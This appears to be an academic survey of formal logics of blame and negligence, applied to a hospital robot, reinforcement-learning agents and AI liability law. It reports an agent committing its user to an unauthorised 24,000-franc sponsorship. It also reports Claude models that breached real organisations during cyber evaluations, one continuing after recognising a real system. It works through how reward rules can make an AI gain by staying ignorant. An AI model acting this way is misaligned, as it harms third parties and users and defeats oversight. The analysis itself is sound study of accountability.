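In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner replace branching time with causal models, which describe how some variables depend on others. They assign probabilities to these models and calculate how much more likely an outcome is under the agent's action than under each alternative. They reduce this difference if the alternative would have been more burdensome, and the largest result is the degree of blameworthiness.

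Suppose that, as far as a robot with an unread chart can tell, the drug has a 20 per cent chance of harming the patient and the substitute a 1 per cent chance. Withholding treatment harms nobody. If we ignore costs for now, the accounts give these verdicts about harm:

| Case | Lorini and colleagues (active form) | Naumov and Tao | Ramírez Abarca | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
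| A: chart unread, drug harms an allergic patient | responsible | to blame | causally responsible | 0.20 |
| B: chart unread, substitute harms an allergic patient | not responsible | to blame | informationally responsible (passive) | 0.01 |
| C: chart read, withholding impossible, drug harms an allergic patient | responsible | not to blame | not responsible | 0.99 |
| D: chart unread, drug given to a patient without the allergy, no harm | not responsible | not to blame | not responsible | 0.20 |

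The robot in B took a smaller risk than the robot in A. Ramírez Abarca still assigns the robot in B the more serious kind of responsibility, because only that robot knew that its choice did not guarantee safety. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the robot in A is twenty times as blameworthy as the robot in B. Naumov and Tao blame both robots, because each knew that withholding treatment would prevent harm.

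The worst conduct is in C, where the robot chooses certain harm over a probably safe alternative. Like Ramírez Abarca's definition, Naumov and Tao's excuses the robot because it had no choice guaranteed to prevent the harm.

In Ramírez Abarca's logic, an agent can be responsible for an outcome without being to blame for it. With the values used earlier (10 for safe treatment, 0 for none and −90 for harm), the substitute is an optimal choice for an allergic patient, though it may harm him. The robot therefore has neither an objective nor a subjective obligation to guarantee his safety, and the harm in A, B and C falls under level 4. The robot can be to blame only for giving the drug, at level 3 in A and at level 1 in C.

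Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give A and D the same degree of blameworthiness, because it depends on the probabilities when the agent acts and not on what happens afterwards. They treat actual causation as a separate part of moral responsibility. Unlike the stit formulas, their account therefore separates taking a bad risk from its result.

Even a very high cost of leaving the patient untreated hardly affects the robot's blame in case A, because the substitute would have reduced the risk by 19 percentage points while still treating him. In B, withholding treatment was the only safer option, so its cost can reduce the robot's blame from 0.01 to almost nothing. Weighing the reduction in risk against its cost comes closer than the stit formulas to the Code's requirement of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. But if the robot in A never thinks of allergies, its blame is 0 by its own probabilities,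 so here too negligence has to be measured by a reasonable agent's probabilities.

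## What the model of the system must contain

Each verdict on the hospital robot relied on a table of everything that could have happened when the robot chose. An investigator usually starts with only a *trace*, the recorded sequence of states in one run of a system. Two pairs of examples, neither taken from the literature, show that a grade of fault cannot be determined from a trace, or even from a complete list of the traces that a system can produce.

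### Same traces, different knowledge

Two dispensing robots work on identical wards and have the same three options as before: the standard drug, the untested substitute or no treatment. One robot has read the patient's chart and the other has not. A log records whether the patient is allergic, what the robot does and whether a medicine harms him, but not whether the robot read the chart.

Both robots can produce the same eight traces, one for each history in the original example. On one trace the patient is allergic, receives the drug and comes to harm. Let φ again be "the patient will be unharmed". K[a]¬φ is true of the robot that has read the chart, so that robot harms him knowingly. It is false of the other robot, which cannot tell m2, where he is allergic, from m1, where he is not. The two models have the same histories and choice cells and differ only in the relation of uncertainty.

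Collecting more logs may not show whether a robot harms patients knowingly. A careful robot that reads charts would stop giving the drug to allergic patients, and this would eventually appear in the statistics. But a robot whose choices do not depend on the chart gives the drug equally often whether or not it has read the chart, so the statistics cannot distinguish a robot that knows about the allergy from one that does not.

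### Same histories, different choices

In the other pair, the systems differ in what the robot controls. A robot gives a patient an infusion through a valve, and three histories run through the moment of choice:

| History | Recorded dose | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | high | harmed |
| h2 | normal | unharmed |
| h3 | none | unharmed |

In one system the valve is sound and the robot sets the dose, so its choice cells are {h1}, {h2} and {h3}. In the other the valve is worn. The robot can only open it or leave it shut, and chance determines whether opening it gives a high or normal dose, so its choice cells are {h1, h2} and {h3}.

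On h1, [a]¬φ is true of the robot with the sound valve, because its choice guarantees harm, and false of the robot with the worn valve, because its choice cell also contains h2. If each robot knows how its valve works, the first harms the patient knowingly, while the second meets only Broersen's condition for acting "knowingly recklessly", K¬[a]φ. The second robot also meets this condition on h2, where the patient comes to no harm and the first robot has done nothing wrong.

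*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) simulates a drone that carries biohazardous material across a windy city and should avoid a playground. Each command to fly in a given direction succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. If a log of its positions shows it over the playground, it may have steered there, or the wind may have pushed it there.

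### The ingredients

These examples show that a model needs choice cells and a relation of uncertainty. It must also assign values to histories that did not happen. Suppose the hospital has run out of the substitute, so the robot can only give the drug or withhold treatment. The patient is allergic to the drug, and the outcome in which it harms him is worth −90. If he would stay ill without treatment, which is worth 0, the robot objectively ought to withhold the drug. If he would die without treatment, which is worth −200, the robot objectively ought to give it. The recorded run, in which he receives the drug and comes to harm, is the same in both cases.

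The full list of ingredients is as follows:

| Ingredient | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| all histories through each moment | □ and ◇: whether the harm was inevitable and whether the agent could have prevented it |
| each agent's choice cells | [a]: what the agent's choice guarantees |
| indistinguishability between indices | K: what the agent knows as it chooses |
| violations or values on every history, including those not taken | obligations and oughts |
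| a standard of what the agent should know | Kʳ: negligence |

Strict liability requires everything in this table except indistinguishability and the standard of knowledge. The reckless and knowing grades also require indistinguishability, and only negligence requires the standard of knowledge. Definitions that measure how substantial a risk is also require probabilities, and a definition of purpose requires the agent's intentions.

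### What the agent could do and what its policy would do

Most work on artificial agents that learn by trial and error uses a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) explains that fixing a policy that assigns one action to each state turns the decision process into a Markov chain, where only chance determines what happens next.

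The alternatives in a stit model must come from the decision process, not from the chain. Suppose a trained robot always gives the standard drug, and an investigator reconstructs its options from its logs. In the resulting model the robot has a single choice cell at every moment, so [a]ψ is equivalent to □ψ, and the deliberative formula [a]ψ ∧ ¬□ψ is false for every ψ. The robot would be like the man thrown off a building, who could not help landing on someone. It would have a better excuse than a robot that harms allergic patients only occasionally, because the second robot's logs contain an alternative.

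A machine's program determines what it will do, but its options are the commands that its hardware would carry out if the program issued them. In this sense the robot can withhold treatment even if its policy never does. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the test for an omission is similarly whether the person was physically able to perform the act, even if someone of his character never would have. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas follow this approach when they convert a decision process into a stit model. Each visit to a state becomes a moment, and every action available in that state becomes a choice cell, whether or not the policy selects it.

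Logs can help to build such a model if the agent that produced them tried different actions. In one test, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a decision process built from the recorded runs of a policy that acted at random. Even then, a log can show that an action is possible, but an action missing from the log may also be possible.

A log can also make a policy look better than it is. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas trained agents in 24 random grid worlds, with an obligation to keep the probability of avoiding coins above 0.75. During training, a filter called a *shield* blocked forbidden actions. Agents that learned only from their rewards therefore never took a forbidden action, but without the shield their final policies would have met the obligation with an average probability below 0.2.

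### Recording actions and observations

An investigator can ask for more detailed logs. *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic* (Boudou and Lorini 2018) defines a trace as an infinite sequence that alternates between states and *joint actions*, which specify what every agent does. Two traces belong to the same choice of an agent if they begin in the same state and with the same action by that agent. The formula [a]φ is true on a trace if φ is true on every trace of the system that belongs to the same choice of agent a.

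This solves half of the problem with the valves. If the log records the command "high dose", the investigator can tell that the robot has a sound valve. But whether the command guarantees harm still depends on what else could have followed it, which a single trace does not show. The investigator needs the set of all possible traces with their actions, which amounts to a model of the system.

To cover knowledge, the log must also record what the robot has observed. Assume that the robot cannot tell two indices apart exactly when its observations and its present action are the same at both. It then never distinguishes between histories in the same choice cell, so K[a]ψ holds if and only if ψ is true on every possible run with the same observations and the same action. For the dispensing robot, this gives a table that classifies each entry in the log by the strongest condition it meets:

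| Observation | drug | substitute | withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| chart not read | ¬K[a]φ | K¬[a]φ | none |
| chart shows no allergy | none | K¬[a]φ | none |
| chart shows an allergy | K[a]¬φ | K¬[a]φ | none |

An auditor with this table can read a grade directly from the log without using modal logic. For example, "Chart shows an allergy, drug, patient harmed" is a case of knowing harm. Drawing up the table, however, required the complete model.

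The table also becomes wrong as soon as the model changes. In each of the following cases, the entry in the log is still "chart shows an allergy, drug, patient harmed":

- **A different observation function.** After a software update, the scanner reports an allergy whenever it cannot read a chart. Some patients with this report can take the drug safely, so K[a]¬φ is false even when the drug harms someone.
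- **A different system.** The hospital begins to admit patients who have already taken a medicine that prevents the allergic reaction, and their charts do not mention it. Again the robot can no longer know that the drug will cause harm.
- **Lost memory.** The robot reads the chart, but its working memory is cleared before it chooses. The log contains an observation that the robot no longer has.
- **Fewer options.** The robot can no longer withhold treatment or give the substitute. K[a]¬φ remains true, but the harm is now inevitable, so the robot does not bring it about in the deliberative sense.

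Judging negligence requires a fuller log. If a reasonable robot would have read the chart, the log must record the chart's contents even if the actual robot never opened it. Negligence then also reduces to a condition on traces, but only for that standard of care. If the standard also requires searching the records of the patient's previous hospital, the log must include those too.

### Models built from runs and games

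Computer scientists already have models with most of these ingredients. An *interpreted system* describes a computer system by the local state of each component and the state of the environment. A *run* gives the state of the whole system at each step. Lomuscio and Sergot's version represents knowledge, and it marks faults by using a component's specification to divide its local states into green and red ones. However, Lomuscio and Sergot leave out time and work with single states, so their models have no histories or choices. They mention colouring whole runs instead of states but do not explore this. Colouring runs would be closer to how a stit model assigns values to histories.

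Ciuni and Lorini, in *Comparing semantics for temporal STIT logic*, add choices to interpreted systems by making an agent's local state the action it is choosing rather than the information it has. Two points on different runs belong to the same moment if they have the same time and environment state, and to the same choice if the agent's local state is also the same. They also require that the environment state determine which atomic propositions are true, that agents choose independently, and that no choice separate runs that have not yet divided.

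A model for grades of fault needs both kinds of local state, which one could combine by pairing the robot's information with its action. Two points would belong to the same choice if they had the same time, environment and action. The robot could not tell two points apart if they had the same information and action, and the auditor's table uses this relation.

Ciuni and Lorini prove that their systems validate the same formulas as several other models of agency in discrete time, but not the same formulas as the original trees of Belnap and his colleagues. The difference concerns which histories exist. If a robot can put off reading a chart from one day to the next without limit, a tree includes a history on which the robot puts it off forever, because every path in a tree counts as a history. A system of runs may contain only runs on which the robot reads the chart at some point. The robot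 will then inevitably read the chart, although on any given day it can still put it off. Anyone who builds a model from completed runs can leave out the endless delay by mistake and fail to notice that a robot might never do its duty.

Boudou and Lorini choose *concurrent game structures*, which many multi-agent logics already use. Such a structure has states, names for actions, and arrows that show where each joint action can lead. One joint action can have several possible results, so a modeller can treat a worn valve as chance, whereas in Broersen's XSTIT the valve would have to be another agent. Boudou and Lorini prove that their structures satisfy the same formulas as the original trees when time is discrete.

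### What a computer can decide

*Satisfiability* is the problem of deciding whether any model makes a formula true. A lawmaker needs to solve it to find out whether a set of rules is consistent. Someone who already has a model of the robot and wants to grade a particular choice can use *model checking*, which determines whether a formula is true in that one model.

The difficulty of satisfiability depends mainly on whether the language includes groups of agents:

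| Language | Satisfiability |
|---|---|
| stit for individuals, without time or with "next" only | NEXPTIME-complete |
| stit for individuals, with "next" and "until" | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| stit for groups, with more than two agents | undecidable |

Boudou and Lorini prove the result for "next" and "until" and cite the others from earlier work. NEXPTIME-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve in exponential time if it may guess. For 2EXPTIME-complete problems, the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. This is no worse than for CTL*, a standard logic of branching time without agents. Group stit is undecidable even if no group has more than two members.

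Broersen says that XSTIT is decidable as a positive side effect of delaying effects to the next state. He contrasts it with logics that have several agents and instantaneous effects, which he describes as undecidable. As the table shows, those logics are undecidable because of how they treat groups, not because of the number of agents. XSTIT also has operators for groups, but it requires only that a larger group can guarantee at least as much as a smaller one. In standard group stit, a group's choice is exactly the combination of its members' choices. Ciuni and Lorini's logic has only one group, that of all agents. It has a complete set of axioms, but whether it is decidable was still open when they wrote.

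These limits are less serious for an investigator than they sound. Grading one robot's fault requires only operators for an individual. Group operators are needed when, for example, two robots each give half of a lethal dose. If a model has finitely many indices, checking a formula such as K[a]¬φ takes little more than going through the indices that the robot cannot tell from the actual one and inspecting the choice cell at each.

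Rules that extend over time are harder to check, and the difficulty depends on how the model is written. Boudou and Lorini give the example of alternating-time temporal logic, which describes what groups can bring about. Checking a formula takes polynomial time if the model lists every state, but is EXPTIME-complete if the model is a short program that generates the states, because such a program can generate exponentially many. Boudou and Lorini do not give a corresponding result for their own stit logic, and they leave the addition of knowledge to future work.

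### Obligations in Markov decision processes

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, complain that most deontic logics have neither algorithms nor models of the systems under obligation. They present what they describe as the first model checker for Horty's logic of the objective ought. The checker works on weighted transition systems, which are graphs of states with numbers on the transitions. They apply it to a published controller for a self-driving car. They also use the logic to express part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's proposed rules for such cars, and find that the rules allow a car to facilitate an accident.

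Their 2024 paper replaces dominance with expected value. A history in the stit model is one possible execution of the decision process, and its value is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Because a trained agent follows a policy rather than making a single choice, the paper adds *strategic* obligations, which cover whatever holds on every history compatible with any optimal strategy. Obligations can include probabilities, as in "the drone avoids the playground with a probability of at least 0.75".

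The algorithm for checking a strategic obligation has three steps:

1. Compute an optimal policy.
2. Delete every action that this policy does not take, which leaves a Markov chain.
3. Use Storm, an existing model checker, to test whether the chain satisfies the content of the obligation.

The first step therefore needs the available actions, although the chain that Storm examines no longer contains them. If several policies are optimal, the algorithm picks one, but the definition requires all of them to satisfy the obligation's content. The algorithm can therefore report an obligation that the agent does not have, though Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that one could extend it to check every optimal policy.

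The checker was tested with 20 formulas on a model of a cart that balances a pole, with 50,000 states, 15 actions in each state and more than three million transitions. For the seven formulas with reported times, checking an obligation took 21 to 25 seconds, and checking whether the agent had any strategy that guaranteed the same result took 47 to 63 seconds. The method can thus handle models far too large to draw by hand.

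It is less clear that the checker finds obligations in the ordinary sense. The drone receives 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 everywhere else, so its optimal policy takes the shortest route, which almost always leads over the playground. By the definition, the drone therefore *ought* to see to it that it will probably fly over the playground. An agent that maximises its reward fulfils every obligation of this kind, so no investigator could find it at fault.

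Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore specify the duty to avoid the playground separately and change the policy until it complies. Their most successful method increases the probability of compliance when that probability is below the threshold, and increases the reward when it is above. With this method, the drone's expected reward fell from a maximum of 142 to nearly 120, which was still about 10 per cent higher than the reward from compliant policies found by their other methods.

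Makarova and Abbas discuss where such a duty comes from if obligations are supposed to follow from values. They suggest there are two rewards, an explicit one for the agent's mission and an implicit one for its duties, which compliant policies maximise. But they never construct the implicit reward. They also consider the idea circular, because deciding which histories should receive a high value requires a criterion for good behaviour, and the formula for the duty already provides one. For a theory of fault, this is a reason to mark violations directly, as Broersen does with V.

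They also give an algorithm that improves a policy under a constraint of this kind. It starts with a compliant policy and goes through the states one at a time, changing the action if this increases the reward and the new action is still likely enough to lead to compliance. They prove that it ends with a compliant policy that no single permissible change can improve. It found the best compliant policy on a process with four states but stopped at a worse one on a process with six. When they let it try random actions in a version with a hazard to avoid, at most 42 of 100 runs reached the best compliant policy.

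The proof appears to have a gap, because the algorithm checks each state against the threshold separately. Suppose a robot must reach its goal with a probability of at least 0.4. Half of its runs fail at once, and the other half pass through a state s, where a careful action succeeds 90 per cent of the time, so the overall probability of success is 0.45. A more rewarding action that succeeds 40 per cent of the time at s would pass the test there, but taking it would lower the overall probability to 0.2.

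None of these logics for Markov decision processes has a knowledge operator. The policy chooses an action for each state, as if the agent always knew which state it was in. Even if the state records whether a robot has read the chart, the policy can depend on the allergy when the robot hasn't read about it. Distinguishing the two dispensing robots would require a model in which the policy depends only on what the robot has observed.

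## Using the grades to specify and judge AI agents

Broersen studied machines in the Responsible Intelligent Systems (REINS) project, which the European Research Council funded. REINS's *Publications Jan Broersen* lists a 2014 article with the same title as the project and a 2015 essay in Dutch about responsible machines and "responsibility gaps". A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm for which nobody is responsible.

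Grades of fault can help with such gaps. Before an AI agent acts, a designer can use a grade as a *constraint*, under which the agent may take the most rewarding choice that does not meet the condition for a violation. After an incident, an investigator can use the same grade as a *verdict* on the system, its operator or its developer.

### Constraints before the act and verdicts after it

A constraint has to guide the agent's choice before anyone knows the outcome, and the agent must be able to tell from its own information whether it is complying. A verdict is about one past choice with a known result, and it can rest on facts the agent did not have.

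A condition can therefore work well for constraining an agent and badly for judging it, or the reverse. The condition ¬K[a]φ, "the robot does not know that its choice keeps the patient safe", was a poor definition of recklessly causing harm, because a robot can meet it without harming anyone. This hardly matters for a constraint, which is meant to stop the robot before there is any harm. An S5 agent also always knows whether it meets the condition. The condition [a]¬φ, "the robot's choice guarantees harm", is useful in a verdict, but a robot that has not read the patient's chart cannot tell whether it is obeying a rule against such choices.

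O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) for the first of these uses on a large scale. They expect AI agents to do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, and such agents could also do things that would be illegal for a human. They therefore want designers to build agents that obey human laws. Many of those laws mention knowledge or intention, so to obey them an agent needs some account of what counts as knowledge in its own case.

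A verdict on the system itself has no direct legal effect at present. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that American law treats an AI system as property, which has no duties and cannot be sued, and that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes denying AI personhood. Engineers can still use the verdict to decide whether to retrain or withdraw a system, and a court can use it as evidence about the people behind the system.

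### When it pays not to know

A badly chosen grade can reward an agent for staying ignorant. The following calculation is not from the literature. Suppose a hospital trains its dispensing robot with rewards. The robot earns 10 points for giving the drug, whether or not the drug harms the patient, and 0 for withholding it. It loses no points for reading the chart. One patient in ten is allergic, the charts record every allergy, and the robot loses 100 points for each violation.

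A robot that never reads charts can give everyone the drug. A robot that reads them can give it to the nine patients in ten who are not allergic, which earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 points on average. The best policy depends on what counts as a violation:

| What counts as a violation | Charts unread, drug for everyone | Charts read, drug only if safe |
|---|---|---|
| knowingly causing harm | 10 | 9 |
| giving the drug without knowing that it is safe | 10 − 100 = −90 | 9 |
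| actually causing harm, whatever the robot knows | 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 0 | 9 |

If only knowing harm is penalised, the ignorant robot scores highest by one point. A heavier penalty makes no difference, because a robot that never opens a chart never incurs it. Training that favours high scores will therefore favour leaving charts unread, even if nobody intends this. Broersen's intermediate condition, K¬[a]φ, has the same weakness, because the ignorant robot does not know that the drug is unsafe for this patient and so keeps its 10 points.

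The other two rules both make reading worthwhile, but under strict liability for actual harm this depends on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of P, the ignorant robot scores 10 − 0.1P, so reading gives a higher score only if P is greater than 10. If reading takes c points off the score and a fraction q of patients are allergic, P must be greater than 10 + c/q. If c is 1, P must be greater than 20 for an allergy that affects one patient in ten, and greater than 1,010 for an allergy that affects one in a thousand.

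Courts have met the same problem with people who deliberately avoid finding things out, which is called *wilful blindness*. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) cites two American cases. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the court accepted suspicion together with deliberate avoidance as a substitute for actual knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required that the fact be highly probable and that the person have taken deliberate actions to avoid learning it.

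This doctrine probably would not cover the robot, because a 10 per cent chance that the next patient is allergic is not a high probability. But over fifty patients, the chance that at least one is allergic is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent. The robot never knows that any particular patient will be harmed, but a designer who has seen these figures can be practically certain that somebody will be, so it makes more sense to judge the designer than the robot.

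To represent wilful blindness in the logic, we have to look at the earlier moment when the robot could still open the chart. Let p be "the patient is allergic". At that moment the following holds:

K◇[a]X(Kp ∨ K¬p) ∧ K[a]X¬(Kp ∨ K¬p)

The robot knows that it could find out about the allergy and that its present choice will leave it ignorant. The formula captures this choice but not the reason for it, so the formula is also true of a nurse who skips the chart because her patient would die while she read it.

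The choice of moment also affects definitions of recklessness that use expected utility. With the earlier values of 10 for safe treatment, 0 for none and −90 for harm, once the robot has decided not to read the chart, giving the drug has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. This is the same as withholding it, so the risk does not count as unjustifiable. Reading the chart first would have had an expected value of 9. An investigator who looks only at the moment of dispensing will therefore miss the fault, which lies in the decision not to read.

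### Rules that forbid almost everything

Penalizing the robot for giving a drug that it does not know to be safe leads it to read the charts, but knowledge in these logics means certainty. If one patient in a million has a dangerous reaction that no chart predicts, the robot never knows that the drug is safe. It then loses 100 points for every dose, so its best policy is to treat nobody.

The hospital might respond by making it a violation to withhold treatment as well, so that every choice is a violation. Giving everyone the drug without reading the charts then scores 10 − 100 = −90. Reading the charts and treating only the patients without a recorded allergy scores 0.9 × (10 − 100) + 0.1 × (0 − 100) = −91. Not reading the charts again scores one point higher, because a penalty that applies whatever the robot does cannot influence its choice.

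Strict liability can also stop treatment altogether. Suppose charts record only half of the allergies. A robot that reads them gives the drug to 95 per cent of patients, earns 9.5 points and harms 5 per cent of all patients. With a penalty of 100, it scores 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. With a penalty of 300, it scores −5.5, so it does better by withholding the drug from everyone. Under a negligence rule, which counts only harms that the chart would have revealed, the careful robot keeps its 9.5 points and the careless one scores 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5. Of the rules considered here, this one fits incomplete records best, once a standard of care is fixed.

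A designer can also replace certainty with a threshold, and allow the drug whenever the robot estimates the risk of harm at below, say, 1 per cent. This rule forbids dispensing without the chart and permits most dispensing with it. But a threshold for each choice doesn't limit the total harm. At a risk of 0.5 per cent per patient, a robot that treats a thousand patients will harm five of them on average without breaking the rule.

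### Measuring intention and knowledge

The hospital robot is simple enough to describe in a table. For systems that learn their behaviour, researchers have tried to replace yes-or-no conditions with measurements.

Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), addresses intention. It proposes two measures for agents in Markov decision processes, *agency* and the *intention quotient*, and uses them to examine a recorded run after the system has caused harm. It also generates counterfactual variants of the situation to gather more evidence. These variants might separate purpose from knowledge in cases where the logic with an intention operator could not. For example, to find out whether the contractor who blew up the warehouse was aiming at the sleeping man, we can ask what he would have done if he could have cleared the site just as cheaply without killing anyone.

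Perrier deals with what a company knows when much of its information sits in databases and language models. A *pipeline* is a procedure for establishing a fact, for instance a search followed by a check of the result. Each pipeline gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ)

Here T is the pipeline's expected time, τ is a reference time that suits the context, and ε is the pipeline's total error rate. Suppose a hospital can search its records for an allergy in two seconds, with an error rate of 3 per cent, and the reference time is one minute. The score is 0.97 / (1 + 2/60), or about 0.94. If the search took a full day in a paper archive, the score would be below 0.001 even with no errors.

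Perrier then assigns a test to each legal standard:

| Standard | Test |
|---|---|
| actual knowledge | The company ran a pipeline with a high enough score. |
| constructive knowledge (what it ought to have known) | It had such a pipeline available, whether or not it ran it. |
| wilful blindness | It deliberately avoided a pipeline that was very cheap or almost certain to be right. |
| recklessness | It relied on a pipeline that its own tests had shown to be unreliable. |
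| negligence | It failed to build systems that could establish a reasonable share of the relevant facts. |

The tests for recklessness and negligence differ in the evidence that the company already holds. A maker of self-driving cars is reckless if it deploys a vision system in snow after developing it only on sunny days and seeing high error rates in simulated winter conditions. A company is negligent if it trains a diagnostic system mainly on one demographic group and never builds tests of how it performs on others. Perrier blurs this distinction by also treating the release of an untested high-stakes system as a sign of recklessness. A company that never tested its product may never have thought of the risk, which would be negligence under the *Model Penal Code*.

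The score has a more basic flaw as a measure of knowledge, because it depends only on speed and error rates and not on whether the proposition is true. A search that reliably settles whether a patient is allergic gets the same score for "he is allergic" as for "he is not allergic". By the test for actual knowledge, a hospital that ran the search would know both. The score is closer to a measure of the ability to know *whether* something is so. Perrier seems to overlook this in a medical device example, which describes a reliable pipeline's score as low when the pipeline reports too many failures. Those failures affect the pipeline's result but don't lower its score. The accompanying experiment used 62 invented documents, four propositions and simulated search times, so it illustrates the calculation but doesn't show that courts would reach the same verdicts.

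### Who answers for an AI agent

The legal proposals of 2026 mostly concern human fault. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) asks who is guilty when an AI agent plans a crime and hires people online to do the physical parts. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. Neither the user nor the developer intended this, the agent has no mind that the law recognises, and the hired workers may not know what they are part of.

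Criminal law has a doctrine for workers of this kind. Krook illustrates it with *Saunders and Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, unaware of the poison, handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder and treated the wife as an *innocent agent*. Under this doctrine, the guilt falls on the person who knew. There may be no such person in the pyramid scheme, which is the responsibility gap.

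Krook considers the liability of four parties in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 cases, he finds one in which the party is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. This count overstates the gap in liability, because five of the nine cases concern AI agents, which his premises already rule out as liable.

To fill this gap, Krook proposes strict liability for users and hired workers where the risks are common knowledge, offences for knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards, and strict liability for developers whose systems endanger society at large. One of his models is Britain's Animals Act 1971. As Krook describes it, a keeper who knew that his animal was dangerous is liable regardless of fault, even if he did not know that it would bite a particular person. Krook concedes that this test would let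 off users whose agents had never misbehaved before.

Mukherjee and Chang use observable features of an AI system as evidence about the people who built and used it. They treat its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. They then place these features in a causal graph to divide blame among developers, deployers and users. The proxy for foresight needs caution, because a system that could have predicted a harm may not have done so when it acted, as with the robot that had an allergy record somewhere in its memory.

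Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies tort law, which covers compensation for harm, starting from the log of the interaction between user and agent. In one reported case, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao thinks a court should check whether the log shows a chain of subgoals linking the harmful step to the user's aim. If it does, as in this case, the agent chose an unauthorised means to an authorised end, and the court should ask who controlled the means. If there is no such chain, the agent has replaced the user's aim with another, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

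Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. Its name recalls the reasonable agent of the logic of negligence, but it requires four design features instead of a state of mind:

- The agent asks for confirmation before any high-risk action.
- It shows how certain it is and where its information comes from.
- It checks during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goals.
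- The developer or deployer keeps tamper-evident logs.

If logs are missing, a court may draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging. Otherwise, a developer could record nothing to avoid adverse findings on any grade that depends on knowledge.

According to Yao, California's AB 316 (2025) prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a standalone defence. Yao adds that the law does not settle how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design. In Broersen's terms, AB 316 removes one more excuse. A defendant may still be able to plead ignorance of a risk where the claim requires knowledge of it.

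### Whether the law needs a machine's state of mind

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the law should not look for a guilty mind in AI agents. Current agents do not have intentions in the way that humans do, so if liability depended on intention, the use of AI might be immune from it. Ayres and Balkin instead recommend the objective standards that the law already applies elsewhere. They hold that the programs are not the responsible actors, and that the law should make the companies that design, train and deploy them bear the costs of the risks they create.

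The hospital's figures partly support them. The rule that required knowledge on the robot's part rewarded ignorance, while strict liability and negligence both made reading the charts worthwhile.

Gervais and Nay (2026) reply in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can treat AI conduct as intentional for particular purposes without granting AI any rights, and they propose factors for deciding when to do so. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they separate an entity's legal status from the attribution of intent and responsibility, and both from governance, which includes liability rules and insurance. A court could then attribute a system's conduct to a developer or user without first deciding whether the system is a person.

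Shruti Rajagopalan also thinks the debate about personhood misses the point, but because the real question is enforcement (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, 2026). She argues that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers can be legal persons because they have human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Some AI agents have no identifiable human in that position. This is a problem for Ayres and Balkin too, since an objective standard achieves little if there is nobody to hold to it.

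The logic suggests another reply, because K concerns an agent's information, not consciousness or intention, and so makes sense even for a database. Objective standards also depend on that information. Whether it was unreasonable for a robot to give the drug depends on whether the allergy was recorded on a chart the robot had read, on a chart it could have read, or not at all. A court that follows Ayres and Balkin in holding only companies liable may still need to know what information the company's system had been given.

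### Three breaches during safety tests

Three incidents disclosed in 2026 show how much an investigator would have to establish to apply each grade. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during exercises in breaking into fictional targets. The instructions told the models that everything was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Anthropic states that neither it nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew this. Fortune (2026) reported the disclosure the next day, but the details come from Anthropic, which has an interest in how the incidents are perceived. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with the evaluation organisation METR.

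| Grade | What one must establish about the model | What one must establish about the developer |
|---|---|---|
| purposely | It was aiming to breach a real organisation. | Somebody wanted this to happen. |
| knowingly | It was aware that the target was real and had not agreed to take part. | Somebody was aware that the tests were open to the internet and that a breach was practically certain. |
| recklessly | It was aware of a substantial risk of this and carried on without justification. | Somebody was aware of a substantial risk of a breach and ran the tests anyway. |
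| negligently | A reasonable agent would have noticed the risk. | A reasonable developer would have noticed and prevented it. |
| strict liability | It entered a real system without permission. | Its tests led to the breach. |

The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and it continued. It seems to have known that the system was real, but it may have believed that the real company was a willing part of the exercise. Anthropic attributes this belief to the model in two of the four runs, but later in the same account gives it as the reason in every run where a model recognised a real system and continued. The grade for the other two runs depends on which statement is right.

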